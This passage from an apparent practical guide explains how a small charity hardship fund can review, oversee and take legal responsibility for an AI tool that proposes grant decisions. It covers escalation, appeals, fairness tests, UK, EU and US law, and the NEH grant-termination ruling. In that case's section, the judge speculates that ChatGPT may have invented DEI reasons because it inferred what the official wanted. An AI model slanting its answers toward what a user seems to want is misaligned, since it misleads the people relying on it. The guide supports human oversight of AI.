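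Evidence from academic conferences has a similar gap. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds in 2021. Ethics reviews can therefore affect acceptance decisions, but the paper also points out that earlier studies did not examine whether such reviews shape research.

Some of Stanford's researchers wanted more specific questions than "what do you think is wrong?", but one warned that more guidance could lead to template answers. The fund can reduce this risk by requiring every answer to refer to a real case, a test result or a named step in its own procedure. It can also keep the first draft of each review and compare it with the final decision. If three reviews in a row change nothing, an outsider should examine all three to see whether the tools were unusually suitable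 or the process has become a formality.

The objection is probably right about forms that one person completes and nobody else reads. It is weaker when a second person has to respond before the tool can go live. Stanford's review met both conditions, though its panel had professors from many departments and was backed by a funding programme.

### The review run on the hardship fund

Suppose the fund reviews its AI before using it. The four people at the meeting might record the following, with invented test results:

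| Step | What the fund records |
|---|---|
| Use and alternative | The AI proposes a decision on all 200 forms. A better form and a spreadsheet would take ten hours more a month. |
| People affected | Applicants, their children and partners, and the volunteers who must explain refusals |
| Criteria | "Household income" becomes "money the applicant can actually use". |
| Test | On 100 old cases, the AI makes ten errors, including six wrong refusals. |
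| Worst plausible harm | The fund refuses a woman who is leaving an abusive partner because it counts his wages. |
| Decision | A limited trial for one month, with proposals hidden until volunteers have decided. Stop if the AI counts a partner's wages again after the fund has corrected its instructions. |
| Review date | At the end of the trial, then three months after launch |

Four of the six wrong refusals involve a partner's wages that the applicant couldn't use. The old wording of the fund's rule required the AI to refuse those four people, so under that wording an accuracy test alone would have counted six errors instead of ten and scored the AI at 94%.

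The review therefore bars the AI from proposing a refusal when another person's earnings take the household over the limit. Instead, the AI must list each person's income separately and pass the case to a staff member without a recommendation. If this applies to 15 forms a month, and each takes ten minutes instead of three, staff will spend an extra hour and three quarters a month on them.

The trustee suggests adding "Can you use this money yourself?" to the form. The former applicant points out that a controlling partner may read the form or fill it in. The staff member will ask by phone instead, after checking that the applicant is free to talk.

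## Ethical review of individual decisions and their results

Once the tool is in use, the hardship fund needs a way to handle cases its rules don't cover, and a way to find and correct decisions that turn out to be wrong.

### When to pass a case to someone else

Escalation means passing a case to a second person or a panel because it meets a condition set in advance. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, recommends preset thresholds for escalation and human decisions on morally ambiguous cases. Preset conditions help because a reviewer who has missed a problem has no reason to ask for a second opinion. The fund could use four:

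- The reviewer is about to refuse the application.
- Something suggests that a child is at risk.
- An important fact falls outside the criteria.
- The reviewer feels uneasy about the decision, even if they can't say why.

A possible risk to a child should go to the staff member responsible for safeguarding on the same day, whatever happens to the grant. In the other cases, the second person should read the form before seeing the AI's proposal or the first reviewer's view. Otherwise the check may add as little as the staff member's confirmation did in the cooker case.

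If the fund escalates 50 refusals and ten other cases a month, and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take ten hours, almost half of the 23 hours that the AI saves.

Unease is the most debatable condition for a second reading because it can come from prejudice as easily as from experience. The fund should check now and then whose applications make volunteers uneasy. It should also limit second readings to perhaps two working days, because they can delay a grant.

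### Reasons in the reviewer's own words

Reviewers should write the notes on their decisions in their own words, since a reason copied from the AI's proposal doesn't show that they read the form. *Bioethics education in clinical settings* (Stolper, Molewijk and Widdershoven, 2016) describes a useful model, a group discussion in which each participant completes the same statement about which option is morally justified, "because of" one value and "despite" another, and how they would limit the damage.

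Suppose a man qualifies for £200 towards rent arrears, but tells a volunteer on the phone that he gambled last month's rent away. The fund's criteria don't mention gambling. After a second person has looked at the case, the note might read:

> Approve because his two children could lose their home, despite the chance that he will gamble again. We'll pay the landlord directly.

To use the word "despite", the reviewer has to name the best argument against the decision. For a refusal, they would have to write down what the applicant will go without. Nobody has shown that this wording improves decisions about grants, but using it takes less than a minute.

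### Moral case deliberation

Some cases need a longer discussion. Moral case deliberation is a structured method that health care staff use to discuss a moral question from their own work. A facilitator guides the discussion without giving the answer. Stolper and colleagues describe one version, the dilemma method, which has ten steps and takes about 90 minutes.

In one example, Harry, a 56-year-old man with an intellectual disability, moved to a new residence while builders renovated his home. Staff promised that he could return. People in his old village often made fun of him, and he is doing well in the new place, but he keeps asking to go back. His supervisor, Marian, doesn't know what to tell him.

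1. **Introduction.** The facilitator explains the method, and the group agrees what it wants from the meeting.
2. **The case.** Marian describes the moment when she felt the problem most strongly, a conversation with Harry in the garden.
3. **The dilemma.** The group words the moral question: "Do we have to do what is promised to Harry?" Marian names two options, letting him return or keeping him where he is, and the harm each would do.
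4. **Clarification.** The others ask about the facts until they can imagine being in her position.
5. **Perspectives.** The group lists what matters to each person involved and what follows from it. For example, Harry's family want to protect him, so they want him kept out of trouble.
6. **Alternatives.** People suggest other options, such as a trial return for a month.
7. **Individual choices.** Everyone writes down a choice, using the "because of" and "despite" wording.
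8. **Dialogue.** The group compares the answers. Carleen, a physiotherapist, would let Harry return because she values his right to choose. John, a caregiver, thinks Harry cares more about people keeping their promises than about choosing where he lives.
9. **Conclusion.** Harry will stay, and the caregiver who made the promise will be asked to explain to him that it was premature.
10. **Evaluation.** The group discusses how the meeting went.

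Participants make their individual choices before the dialogue, so quieter people commit to a view before they hear a confident colleague. The group doesn't have to reach a consensus.

The example also shows a weakness of the method. Harry wasn't in the room, and the group's conclusion about what he really wanted supported the option that most members had already chosen. Stolper and colleagues advise facilitators to ask whether the group has represented an absent person well, and to consider checking afterwards. At the fund, somebody could phone the applicant to check.

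#### What evaluations found

*Impact of moral case deliberation in healthcare settings* (Haan, van Gurp and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 25 studies of moral case deliberation and similar methods. Staff often said they understood their colleagues better and felt more confident. Evidence of better patient care was limited and mostly came from the staff themselves. In several studies, people changed their opinions about the case little or not at all. One Swedish study with a control group found that such discussions did not improve how psychiatric staff handled ethical issues.

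*Conceptualizing the impact of moral case deliberation* (De Snoo-Trimp, van Gurp and Molewijk, 2022) examines what happened after moral case deliberation sessions at a Dutch care organisation. Staff reported better cooperation with each other and with clients' relatives, but they disagreed about whether clients' situations had improved. Some were disappointed when nothing followed from a session.

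*Effects of ethics communication in health care* (Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a shorter method, in which staff held one-hour discussions once a month. Nine Swedish hospital wards were assigned to hold the discussions or carry on as usual, and 58 staff completed all the questionnaires. The discussions made no significant difference to moral distress, the frustration and guilt people feel when obstacles stop them acting on their values. After six months, staff on the discussion wards rated their ethical climate at 43.9 out of 60, compared with 36.8 on the other wards, but the discussion wards had started slightly higher and neither group's change over time was statistically significant.

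The fund therefore has some reason to expect that discussions will help its volunteers work together, but little evidence that applicants will get better decisions. None of these studies involved AI.

#### A version for a small team

The method has also been tried outside hospitals and care homes. *Evaluation of moral case deliberation at the Dutch Health Care Inspectorate* describes eight monthly sessions at a regulator, whose staff judge other people's cases from an office, much as the fund's volunteers do. However, a 90-minute meeting of five people takes seven and a half hours of their combined time, and an applicant without a cooker can't wait for the next meeting.

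*Navigating Ethical Challenges in CAR-T Treatment*, a paper on a cancer therapy, notes that a group can discuss a decision before or after it is made. The fund could do both. For an urgent case, the reviewer and a second person could talk for 15 minutes about who the decision affects, what those people would lose under each option and whether there is a third option, such as paying the landlord directly. Once a month, five people could spend an hour on a case that the fund has already decided. The trial's five-step method would suit this meeting: participants tell the story, talk about the feelings involved, name the dilemma, look at it from several sides and choose what to do.

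Haan and colleagues found that the facilitator should be neutral and come from outside the team. The outsider who helped review the tool before launch could take this role. Each meeting should end with a named person responsible for any change to the rules.

### Telling applicants and reading appeals afresh

An applicant can correct a mistake only if she knows what the fund believed about her. In the cooker case, the letter could have said:

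> We can't give you a grant for a cooker. An AI program compared your form with our rules. Priya, a member of our staff, then read your form and made the decision. Our limit for household income is £400 a week, and we understood that yours is £620. If that's wrong, for example because £620 is for a fortnight, please call or text Priya. You can also ask for a fresh decision without giving a reason. Asking won't affect future applications.

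One text message would then have corrected the error. The letter has to be true, so the fund can't send it if Priya only clicked "confirm". The application form should also mention the AI, because successful applicants never get a refusal letter.

Someone who has not seen the AI's proposal should read the appeal. They should see the original form and anything the applicant has added, but not the proposal or the first reviewer's note, which may repeat the AI's reasoning. They will still know that the fund refused the application. To hide this too, a staff member could add the new information to the form and place it among that week's new applications.

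A reviewer who is new to a case can still misunderstand a rule in the same way the first reviewer did. Appeals about what a rule means, or whether it is fair, should go to a trustee.

### Who appeals

If few people appeal, the trustees may conclude that the decisions are good. The best figures on this come from US health insurance. They are only a rough guide for a charity, because in health insurance the sums are larger and doctors can appeal for their patients.

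KFF, a US health policy research organisation, reports in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) that insurers selling through the federal marketplace refused about 85 million in-network claims. People appealed about 263,000 of these refusals, or 0.3%, and insurers reversed slightly more than a third of those appealed. Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, private insurance mainly for older Americans. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, people appealed 11.5% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

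People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than 80.7%. But with so many refusals reversed, it's hard to believe that everyone who didn't appeal had received the right decision.

People on low incomes are less likely to contest a refusal. Scholars Strategy Network reports that a patient earning $25,000 a year was 9 percentage points less likely to appeal than one earning $100,000. University of Massachusetts Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden from Health Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) describes a study of 51,299 refused claims with a similar result. In that study, patients from marginalised racial and ethnic groups also contested fewer refusals, but succeeded more often when they did, possibly because they contested only the most obvious mistakes. The researchers found no link with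 education, and they couldn't tell whether the patient or the doctor's office had contested each claim.

Some people don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

Suppose the fund wrongly refuses six people a month, and one in ten of them appeals. The trustees would hear from about seven people a year, while 65 others would go without help they qualified for. Someone has to re-read a random sample of unchallenged refusals to find those people.

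### What the person judged would need

Most checks in this field are designed for the person who uses the AI. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that the focus should be on the person judged. A caseworker may exercise sound judgement, but Ji thinks the central question is whether the person judged has room to "understand, question, and reshape" the decision. Ji writes mainly about choices that shape a life, such as a career, and argues philosophically, without testing any remedy. A grant for a cooker is a smaller matter, but a family refused a grant for rent arrears can lose its home.

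To understand a refusal, the applicant needs the facts and the rule the fund used, in a language she reads. To question it, she needs a free way to reply, enough time, and someone to help if she finds forms difficult. She also needs to believe that complaining won't count against her next time, and a sentence in a letter may not convince her. An advice centre independent of the fund could speak for her.

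Reshaping the decision requires more from the fund. Research on "recourse" examines what a person could do differently to get a different result, such as sending a clearer payslip. Ji objects that recourse usually takes the target for granted. An applicant who thinks the fund is wrong to count her adult son's wages needs to reach the trustees, who can change the rule, rather than get advice on how to meet it.

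Ji also asks institutions to keep durable records, to let people revisit decisions, and to repair the damage when a decision fails. For the fund, repair could mean reserving £500 a month so that it can still pay grants won on appeal after the rest of the month's money has run out.

This helps only people who come forward, and the insurance figures suggest that few will. Reviewers may refuse more readily if they assume that anyone with a good case will appeal. The fund needs both a good appeals process and checks that don't require the applicant to act.

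### A fairness check and its limits

One such check compares results between groups. Suppose 30 of the fund's 200 applicants say they belong to one ethnic group when answering an optional question whose answers reviewers never see. The fund approves 18 of the 30 (60%) and 128 of the other 170 (75%), a gap of 15 percentage points.

If p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is approximately:

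(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

This gives a gap of −15 points, with an interval from about −34 to +3. The data are therefore compatible with either no underlying gap or a very large one. Five more approvals in the smaller group would have removed the gap. It would be wrong to tell the trustees that the check found no unfairness, because it could easily have missed a serious problem.

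A clear gap between groups wouldn't prove unfairness either, because more people in one group may have incomes above the limit. The fund would have to compare how often it refuses eligible applicants in each group, which leaves even fewer cases to compare.

#### Pooling months

If the same approval rates continued for four months, the interval would narrow to about −25 to −6, and chance would no longer be a good explanation for the gap. Smaller gaps take much longer to establish, and a steady gap of 5 points would need more than a year of data before the interval excluded zero.

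The fund should decide beforehand how many months to pool. If it checks every month and stops as soon as the gap looks significant, it will raise too many false alarms. It also shouldn't combine months from before and after a change to the AI or the rules, since averaging them could mask a problem in one period.

#### Reading matched pairs

Reading cases can reveal a cause that percentages can't. Without looking at the decisions, a staff member matches each of the 30 applicants with someone outside the group who has a similar income, household and request. Somebody else then reads the pairs in which only one person got a grant.

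Suppose nine pairs have different results, and in seven of them the fund refused the applicant from the smaller group. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of bias. But if the reasons given for five of those seven refusals include a blurred payslip, and the matched applicants' payslips were just as blurred, the fund has found a problem it can fix. The staff member shouldn't match people on how the AI described their documents, because that could hide the difference the fund is looking for.

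#### Changing only the name

The fund can also test the AI directly. A staff member takes 40 old applications, removes identifying details and submits each one twice, with a name typical of a different group each time. The name has to change on the form, on the payslip and in the email address, while everything else stays the same.

Because the AI's answers can vary by chance, the fund should also submit each form twice unchanged. If changing the name alters six verdicts and resubmitting the same form alters five, the test is little evidence that names affect the verdicts. If changing the name alters 12 verdicts and ten of those changes go against the same group, the fund should stop using the AI's proposals until it knows why.

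A good result shows only that the AI isn't reacting to names. It could still respond to an address or the way someone writes English. The test can't detect bias among the reviewers either, so the fund still needs each group's figures from before and after review.

### A log of overrides and complaints

The fund should record overrides, complaints and appeals in one place, because they often concern the same fault. Each entry should include the date, the case number, the AI's proposal, the final decision, the reason for any change and the version of the AI, if the supplier gives one. If two overrides and a complaint in March all involve fortnightly pay, the form needs a clearer question about pay. Sensitive details can stay in the case file.

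A staff member could read the log each month and look for any reason that appears three times. The total number of overrides is harder to interpret, because if it falls from 21 a month to 8, the AI may have improved or the volunteers may have stopped reading the forms. The log contains only problems that somebody noticed, so the fund has to read it alongside the random sample.

### When to suspend the tool

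A rule such as "stop if we find more than two wrong refusals in a month" will sometimes stop a tool that hasn't got worse. If wrong refusals occur independently and average one a month, chance alone will produce three or more in about 8% of months, or roughly once a year. If the average rises to three a month, the rule will stop the tool in 58% of months. A week's pause gives the volunteers about five extra hours of work, so an unnecessary stop once a year seems acceptable.

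The number of known errors depends on how thoroughly the fund checks for them, and a month without any re-reading will probably produce none. The fund should therefore stop using the tool after certain events regardless of the count, such as a serious harm caused by an AI error or a name test in which the tool clearly treats one group worse.

Any member of staff or volunteer should be able to pause the tool, but only the trustees should be able to restart it, after testing it again on old cases, including the kind that went wrong. The fund also needs to check in advance that it can still process applications with the AI's proposals switched off, which requires enough people to decide 200 a month by hand.

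The Humanitarian Leadership Academy advises organisations to stop after a serious error, report it and make sure the right people know. For the fund, those people include the applicants. If the AI has been treating fortnightly pay as weekly since June, somebody should re-read every refusal since then that depended on income, contact the people the fund wrongly refused and offer them the grant without waiting for an appeal.

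## Legal duties and responsibility for the final decision

If the fund has wrongly refused people since June, the trustees need to know which laws apply and who is responsible for the mistakes. The answer depends partly on whether a person really made the decisions, because some laws give people extra rights when software decides alone. Other laws apply even if a person has the final say.

### How much human involvement the law requires

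The table shows the position in October 2026.

| Law | What counts as human involvement | Are small organisations and charities covered? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision | Yes | Yes |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful human involvement" | Yes | Yes, since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The duties apply even if a person decides | Yes, if the use is "high-risk" | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
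| California privacy rules | A reviewer who understands the output, analyses it and can change the decision | Mostly no | Duties for existing uses start in January 2027 |
| California employment rules | The rules apply even if a person decides | Yes, with five or more employees, except religious nonprofits | Yes, since October 2025 |

#### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation can make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Refusing someone help with rent arrears would probably be significant enough, but it is less clear whether refusing £180 for a cooker would be.

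An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone approve automated decisions without reviewing them. EU data protection regulators said in 2018 guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be unable to get an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

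The court didn't say how much reliance is too much, and a language model's recommendation to refuse differs from a credit score. But a charity that follows almost every recommendation can't safely assume that Article 22 doesn't apply just because a volunteer clicks to confirm each one. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so organisations that work in the EU should check the current text.

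#### The UK's test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law. A decision is now solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act also made such decisions easier to justify. In most cases, an organisation can let software make a significant decision if it tells the person, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request.

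Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity. This matters to the hardship fund because many applicants mention an illness or disability. The fund would usually need an applicant's explicit consent before the AI alone could refuse them partly because of such information.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, says in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers should weigh the AI's recommendation, consider all the available information and have real authority to disagree. If they routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they assessed the cases, the decisions may legally count as solely automated. The ICO put this guidance under review after the Act passed, so a charity should check for a newer version. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

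The fund's current arrangement could meet this test for refusals if volunteers read the forms, but it would fail for 150 approvals that somebody accepts with one click. Since June 2026, UK organisations of every size have also had to give people a way to complain about the use of their personal data, and to acknowledge complaints within 30 days. The Equality Act's ban on discrimination applies whether a person or software decides.

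#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, reject their output and stop them. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with enough competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the systems, keep their logs for at least six months and tell people when a system helps to make decisions about them.

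High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and deciding, on behalf of a public authority, who qualifies for essential public benefits. A small firm with a recruitment tool is therefore covered, but a privately funded hardship fund probably isn't. A firm that uses a general chatbot to rank CVs may have more duties than one that buys a recruitment tool, because a firm that gives a chatbot a high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of a developer.

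These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. UK organisations are covered if people use the AI's output in the EU.

#### California

California's privacy rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions, according to *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley. Technology substantially replaces a person if it makes the decision without human involvement. From 2027, businesses that use it for significant decisions must tell people, give them access to information about its use and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

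These rules cover for-profit businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $26.6 million or trade in large amounts of personal data. They therefore exclude most small firms and nearly all charities.

The state's employment rules are much broader, covering software that makes employment decisions or helps a person make them. Employers must keep the related records for four years. A charity with six employees that uses AI to rank job applicants has to follow these rules even if the manager reads every CV.

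### The humanities grants case

The most detailed court ruling on people who followed an AI's recommendations also concerns grants. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, museums and public education. In early April 2025, the government ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and individual grant holders sued, and on 7 May 2026 a federal court in New York ruled in their favour in American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities.

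#### How ChatGPT's answers became decisions

According to the judge's account in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), President Trump ordered agencies in January 2025 to end grants connected to "DEI", or diversity, equity and inclusion. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. Two officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the president had created to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had ever administered grants.

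Fox wanted to find more grants to end, including among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He submitted short descriptions of grants to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be yes or no with a brief explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he later admitted he was unsure what ChatGPT took it to mean. He and Cavanaugh didn't read the grant applications.

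ChatGPT returned "yes" for a whaling museum's exhibition because it would be "inclusive". It also returned "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes and for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but "no" for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have invented reasons because it inferred that Fox wanted them. This is speculation, and ChatGPT answered no for some projects. The wording of the question alone may explain the results, since almost any humanities project can be read as relating "at all" to diversity or inclusion.

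Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose which grants to end. About 1,477 grants went on the cancellation lists, and only about 40 from the previous administration survived. McMahon found that 1,057 of the grants ended solely because of a DEI label.

The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, had legal authority over the grants but did not make the final decision. Nobody told him that Fox had used ChatGPT. He asked Fox to spare projects whose explanations showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters and sent them with McDonald's typed signature, which McMahon calls a "fig leaf".

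#### What the court decided

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any unlawful classification. McMahon rejected this because ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and officials had adopted its answers as their own. She found "not a scintilla of evidence" that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed the explanations. The government couldn't name one case in which Fox had rejected ChatGPT's answer and kept the grant.

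McMahon ruled that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing people for viewpoints and political associations it disliked, and the Fifth Amendment by choosing which grants to end according to characteristics such as race, religion and sex. She also ruled that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants. She declared the terminations void and ordered the government to withdraw them, but didn't require it to pay the money immediately.

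The lack of review was not a separate ground for the ruling. The plaintiffs had also claimed that the government acted arbitrarily, which would have addressed the quality of the review more directly, but McMahon declined to hear that claim. She also says it made no difference whether the DEI labels were correct. Even if Fox had read every application and labelled each one correctly, he would still have been applying an unconstitutional criterion.

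The ruling may not be final. The federal appeals court for New York is considering the case, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. Its summary, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, focuses on the Fifth Amendment question.

#### What lawyers tell private organisations

The First and Fifth Amendments restrict the government, so the ruling doesn't oblige a private charity or shop to review its AI's output. But law firms present it as a warning to private clients. LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* (2026), for example, is addressed to private schools and colleges. Sidley argues that courts and regulators could raise similar problems with any organisation's use of AI.

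Sidley recommends that organisations have people who know the subject write the prompts, document real human review, tell decision-makers how AI was used and assume that prompts could become evidence. This advice rests on predictions about how other courts may reason, and it comes from a firm that sells advice on such risks. A 2024 decision in British Columbia gives some support to the view that private organisations can't blame their software, though it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

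The advice about prompts applies to the hardship fund. Asking a model whether an application shows "genuine hardship" repeats Fox's mistake, because the model has to use its own definition.

The advice about records also matters because an organisation may have to disclose them. In the NEH case, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, it produced about 3,700 more. An applicant to a UK charity may not need to sue to see records about her. She can ask for a copy of her personal data, which would normally include the AI's proposal about her and the volunteer's notes.

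Sidley considers it a red flag when reviewers never disagree with the AI, but the strength of that warning depends on the number of cases. Suppose 2% of the refusals the fund's AI proposes are wrong, and a perfect reviewer corrects every one. The chance of no overrides in a month with 50 proposed refusals is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Over a year with 600, it is close to zero. One month without an override is therefore no cause for concern, but a year without one would suggest that nobody is really checking.

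### Trustees' and directors' duties

Trustees in England and Wales must act in their charity's best interests, manage its resources responsibly and use reasonable care and skill. The Charity Commission, their regulator, has published an article about AI but doesn't plan formal guidance, according to Mondaq. Trustees therefore have to work out how these duties apply to AI. The duties don't forbid its use, and saving 23 hours a month could be a good reason for it. But trustees who adopted a tool without testing it, then ignored complaints about fortnightly pay, would struggle to show reasonable care.

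Company directors have similar duties under the Companies Act 2006, including a duty to exercise independent judgement. They owe these duties to the company, not to a job applicant whom its software rejects. Trustees likewise owe their duties mainly to the charity and its purposes. An applicant to the fund who receives a poor decision can complain to it or use her data protection and equality rights, but she usually can't sue the trustees just because they managed the AI badly.

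Trustees share responsibility even if only one of them understands the tool. If they breach their duties and the charity loses money, they may have to make up the loss, although a court can excuse those who acted honestly and reasonably. Trustees of an unincorporated charity face more financial risk because the charity isn't a separate legal person, so they may be personally liable for its contracts and debts.

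The Fundraising Regulator has issued more specific guidance, but it covers fundraising, not decisions about who receives help. It encourages charities to assess risks in proportion to the use, test tools first and publish an AI policy, according to Mondaq. Charities should also train staff, keep records of checks where appropriate and think carefully before putting non-public information into a public tool. The hardship fund could reasonably apply the same standards to its grants, because a bad refusal, which can leave a family without a cooker, is more serious than a badly targeted appeal that annoys a donor.

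### What is known of volunteers' liability

Very little law deals with volunteers who approve an AI's recommendation, so their position has to be inferred from general rules. In the UK, data protection duties usually fall on the organisation that decides how to use the data, not on a volunteer who follows its instructions. A charity can also be legally responsible for a volunteer's negligence if their relationship resembles employment.

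UK volunteers have no general immunity from being sued. In England and Wales, a 2015 law requires courts hearing negligence claims to consider whether the person was acting for the benefit of society, but it doesn't prevent a claim. An applicant would still find it hard to sue a volunteer over a refused grant, because applicants normally have no right to the money and courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. The risk is greater in a clinic, where a volunteer who accepts a wrong triage recommendation could delay urgent treatment and cause physical harm.

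The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally protects nonprofit volunteers from liability for ordinary negligence while they act within their role. It doesn't cover gross negligence or violations of civil rights law, and it doesn't protect the nonprofit itself. A volunteer who passed along a discriminatory recommendation might therefore lose the Act's protection.

In the UK, it can be a crime to knowingly or recklessly disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. A volunteer who pastes applications into a free chatbot after the fund has forbidden it could commit this offence. The fund should give volunteers clear written instructions and ask its insurer whether its policy covers volunteers and their use of AI.

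### Whether required oversight legitimises flawed tools

These laws assume that a suitably trained person with enough authority can control an AI system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 oversight policies and concludes that people largely can't provide the oversight the policies require. Green argues that the assumption also does harm, because requiring oversight reassures the public that somebody is in control. Governments can then adopt flawed tools that they would otherwise have to fix or abandon, and frontline staff take the blame for errors that began with managers or suppliers.

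In the EU and the UK, some of an applicant's rights under data protection law depend on the decision being solely automated. If the fund adds a volunteer who appears to decide but checks nothing, the applicant may seem to lose those rights without gaining any protection. The requirement that human involvement be "meaningful" is supposed to prevent this, but she can't see whether anybody read her form. The fund can avoid the problem by using its refusal letter to offer everyone an explanation and a fresh decision, whatever the law requires.

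People sometimes do catch an algorithm's errors, as the child welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County did, and this could be raised as an objection to Green. But the staff had correct records that many reviewers lack, so their success shows only that oversight can work under particular conditions. Green proposes requiring agencies to prove that those conditions exist. An agency would first justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could go ahead.

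Another reply is that courts can look past a signature to see who made the decision, as McMahon did with McDonald's, so a nominal decision-maker won't always make a process legitimate. However, that took a year of litigation by national associations and grant holders with lawyers. Someone who has just been refused a cooker is unlikely to obtain the fund's spreadsheets this way.

A weak human check is safer than none if it removes more harm than it adds and nobody uses it to justify accepting a worse tool. But trustees may well approve an AI with a 10% error rate because "a volunteer checks everything", when they would have rejected it without that check. If the volunteers catch few of its errors, applicants would have been safer without the promise of review.

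Green was writing about governments, and a small charity can't hold a public consultation on every tool. It can still follow his main principle by counting human review as a safeguard only once it has evidence that its reviewers catch errors. Until the fund has measured how well they do so, a volunteer's signature identifies who handled the case but is little evidence that the decision was right.

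### Whether the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system, such as a reviewer, can take the blame for its failure even if they had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the reviewer protects the reputation of the system and of those who designed it.

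One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it was closed because of an indicator light, which showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the control room had given them misleading information. A volunteer is in a similar position if they see "household income exceeds the limit" with no sign that the AI guessed the pay period.

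Elish's cases show how the nearest person can get the blame, but we can't tell from a few well-known accidents how often this happens. In the NEH ruling, by contrast, McMahon held the government responsible for DOGE's use of ChatGPT and didn't accept that McDonald's signature made the decision his. Under data protection law, the organisation is also usually responsible. But a volunteer can suffer without being sued, for example if the fund apologises for "human error", asks her to leave and keeps using the same tool.

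Some operators deserve blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and they criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors didn't charge the company. Her inattention and Uber's poor supervision both contributed to the death, so blaming one doesn't excuse the other.

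Telling reviewers they will never be responsible for anything is also risky. Like the nurses who checked medicines in pairs, volunteers might take less care if they thought somebody else would answer for every mistake.

A fairer approach is to hold people responsible for what they could control. In the cooker case, suppose the volunteer had ten minutes, a readable payslip marked "fortnightly" and the power to change the refusal, but never opened the payslip. She is then partly responsible for the error. If she had two minutes and a blurred scan, and needed a busy manager's permission to change anything, whoever designed that process is mainly responsible. In both cases, the trustees still have to answer to the applicant.

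The sign-off should therefore record what the volunteer checked, not ask her to guarantee the result. For example:

> I read the form and checked the income and pay period against the payslip. I had enough time and could have changed the decision.

A volunteer shouldn't sign the statement if any part of it is untrue. She should write what was missing, such as "payslip unreadable", and pass the case on. If volunteers often can't sign, the trustees need to change the workload, the form or the tool.

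## Running the process with few staff and changing volunteers

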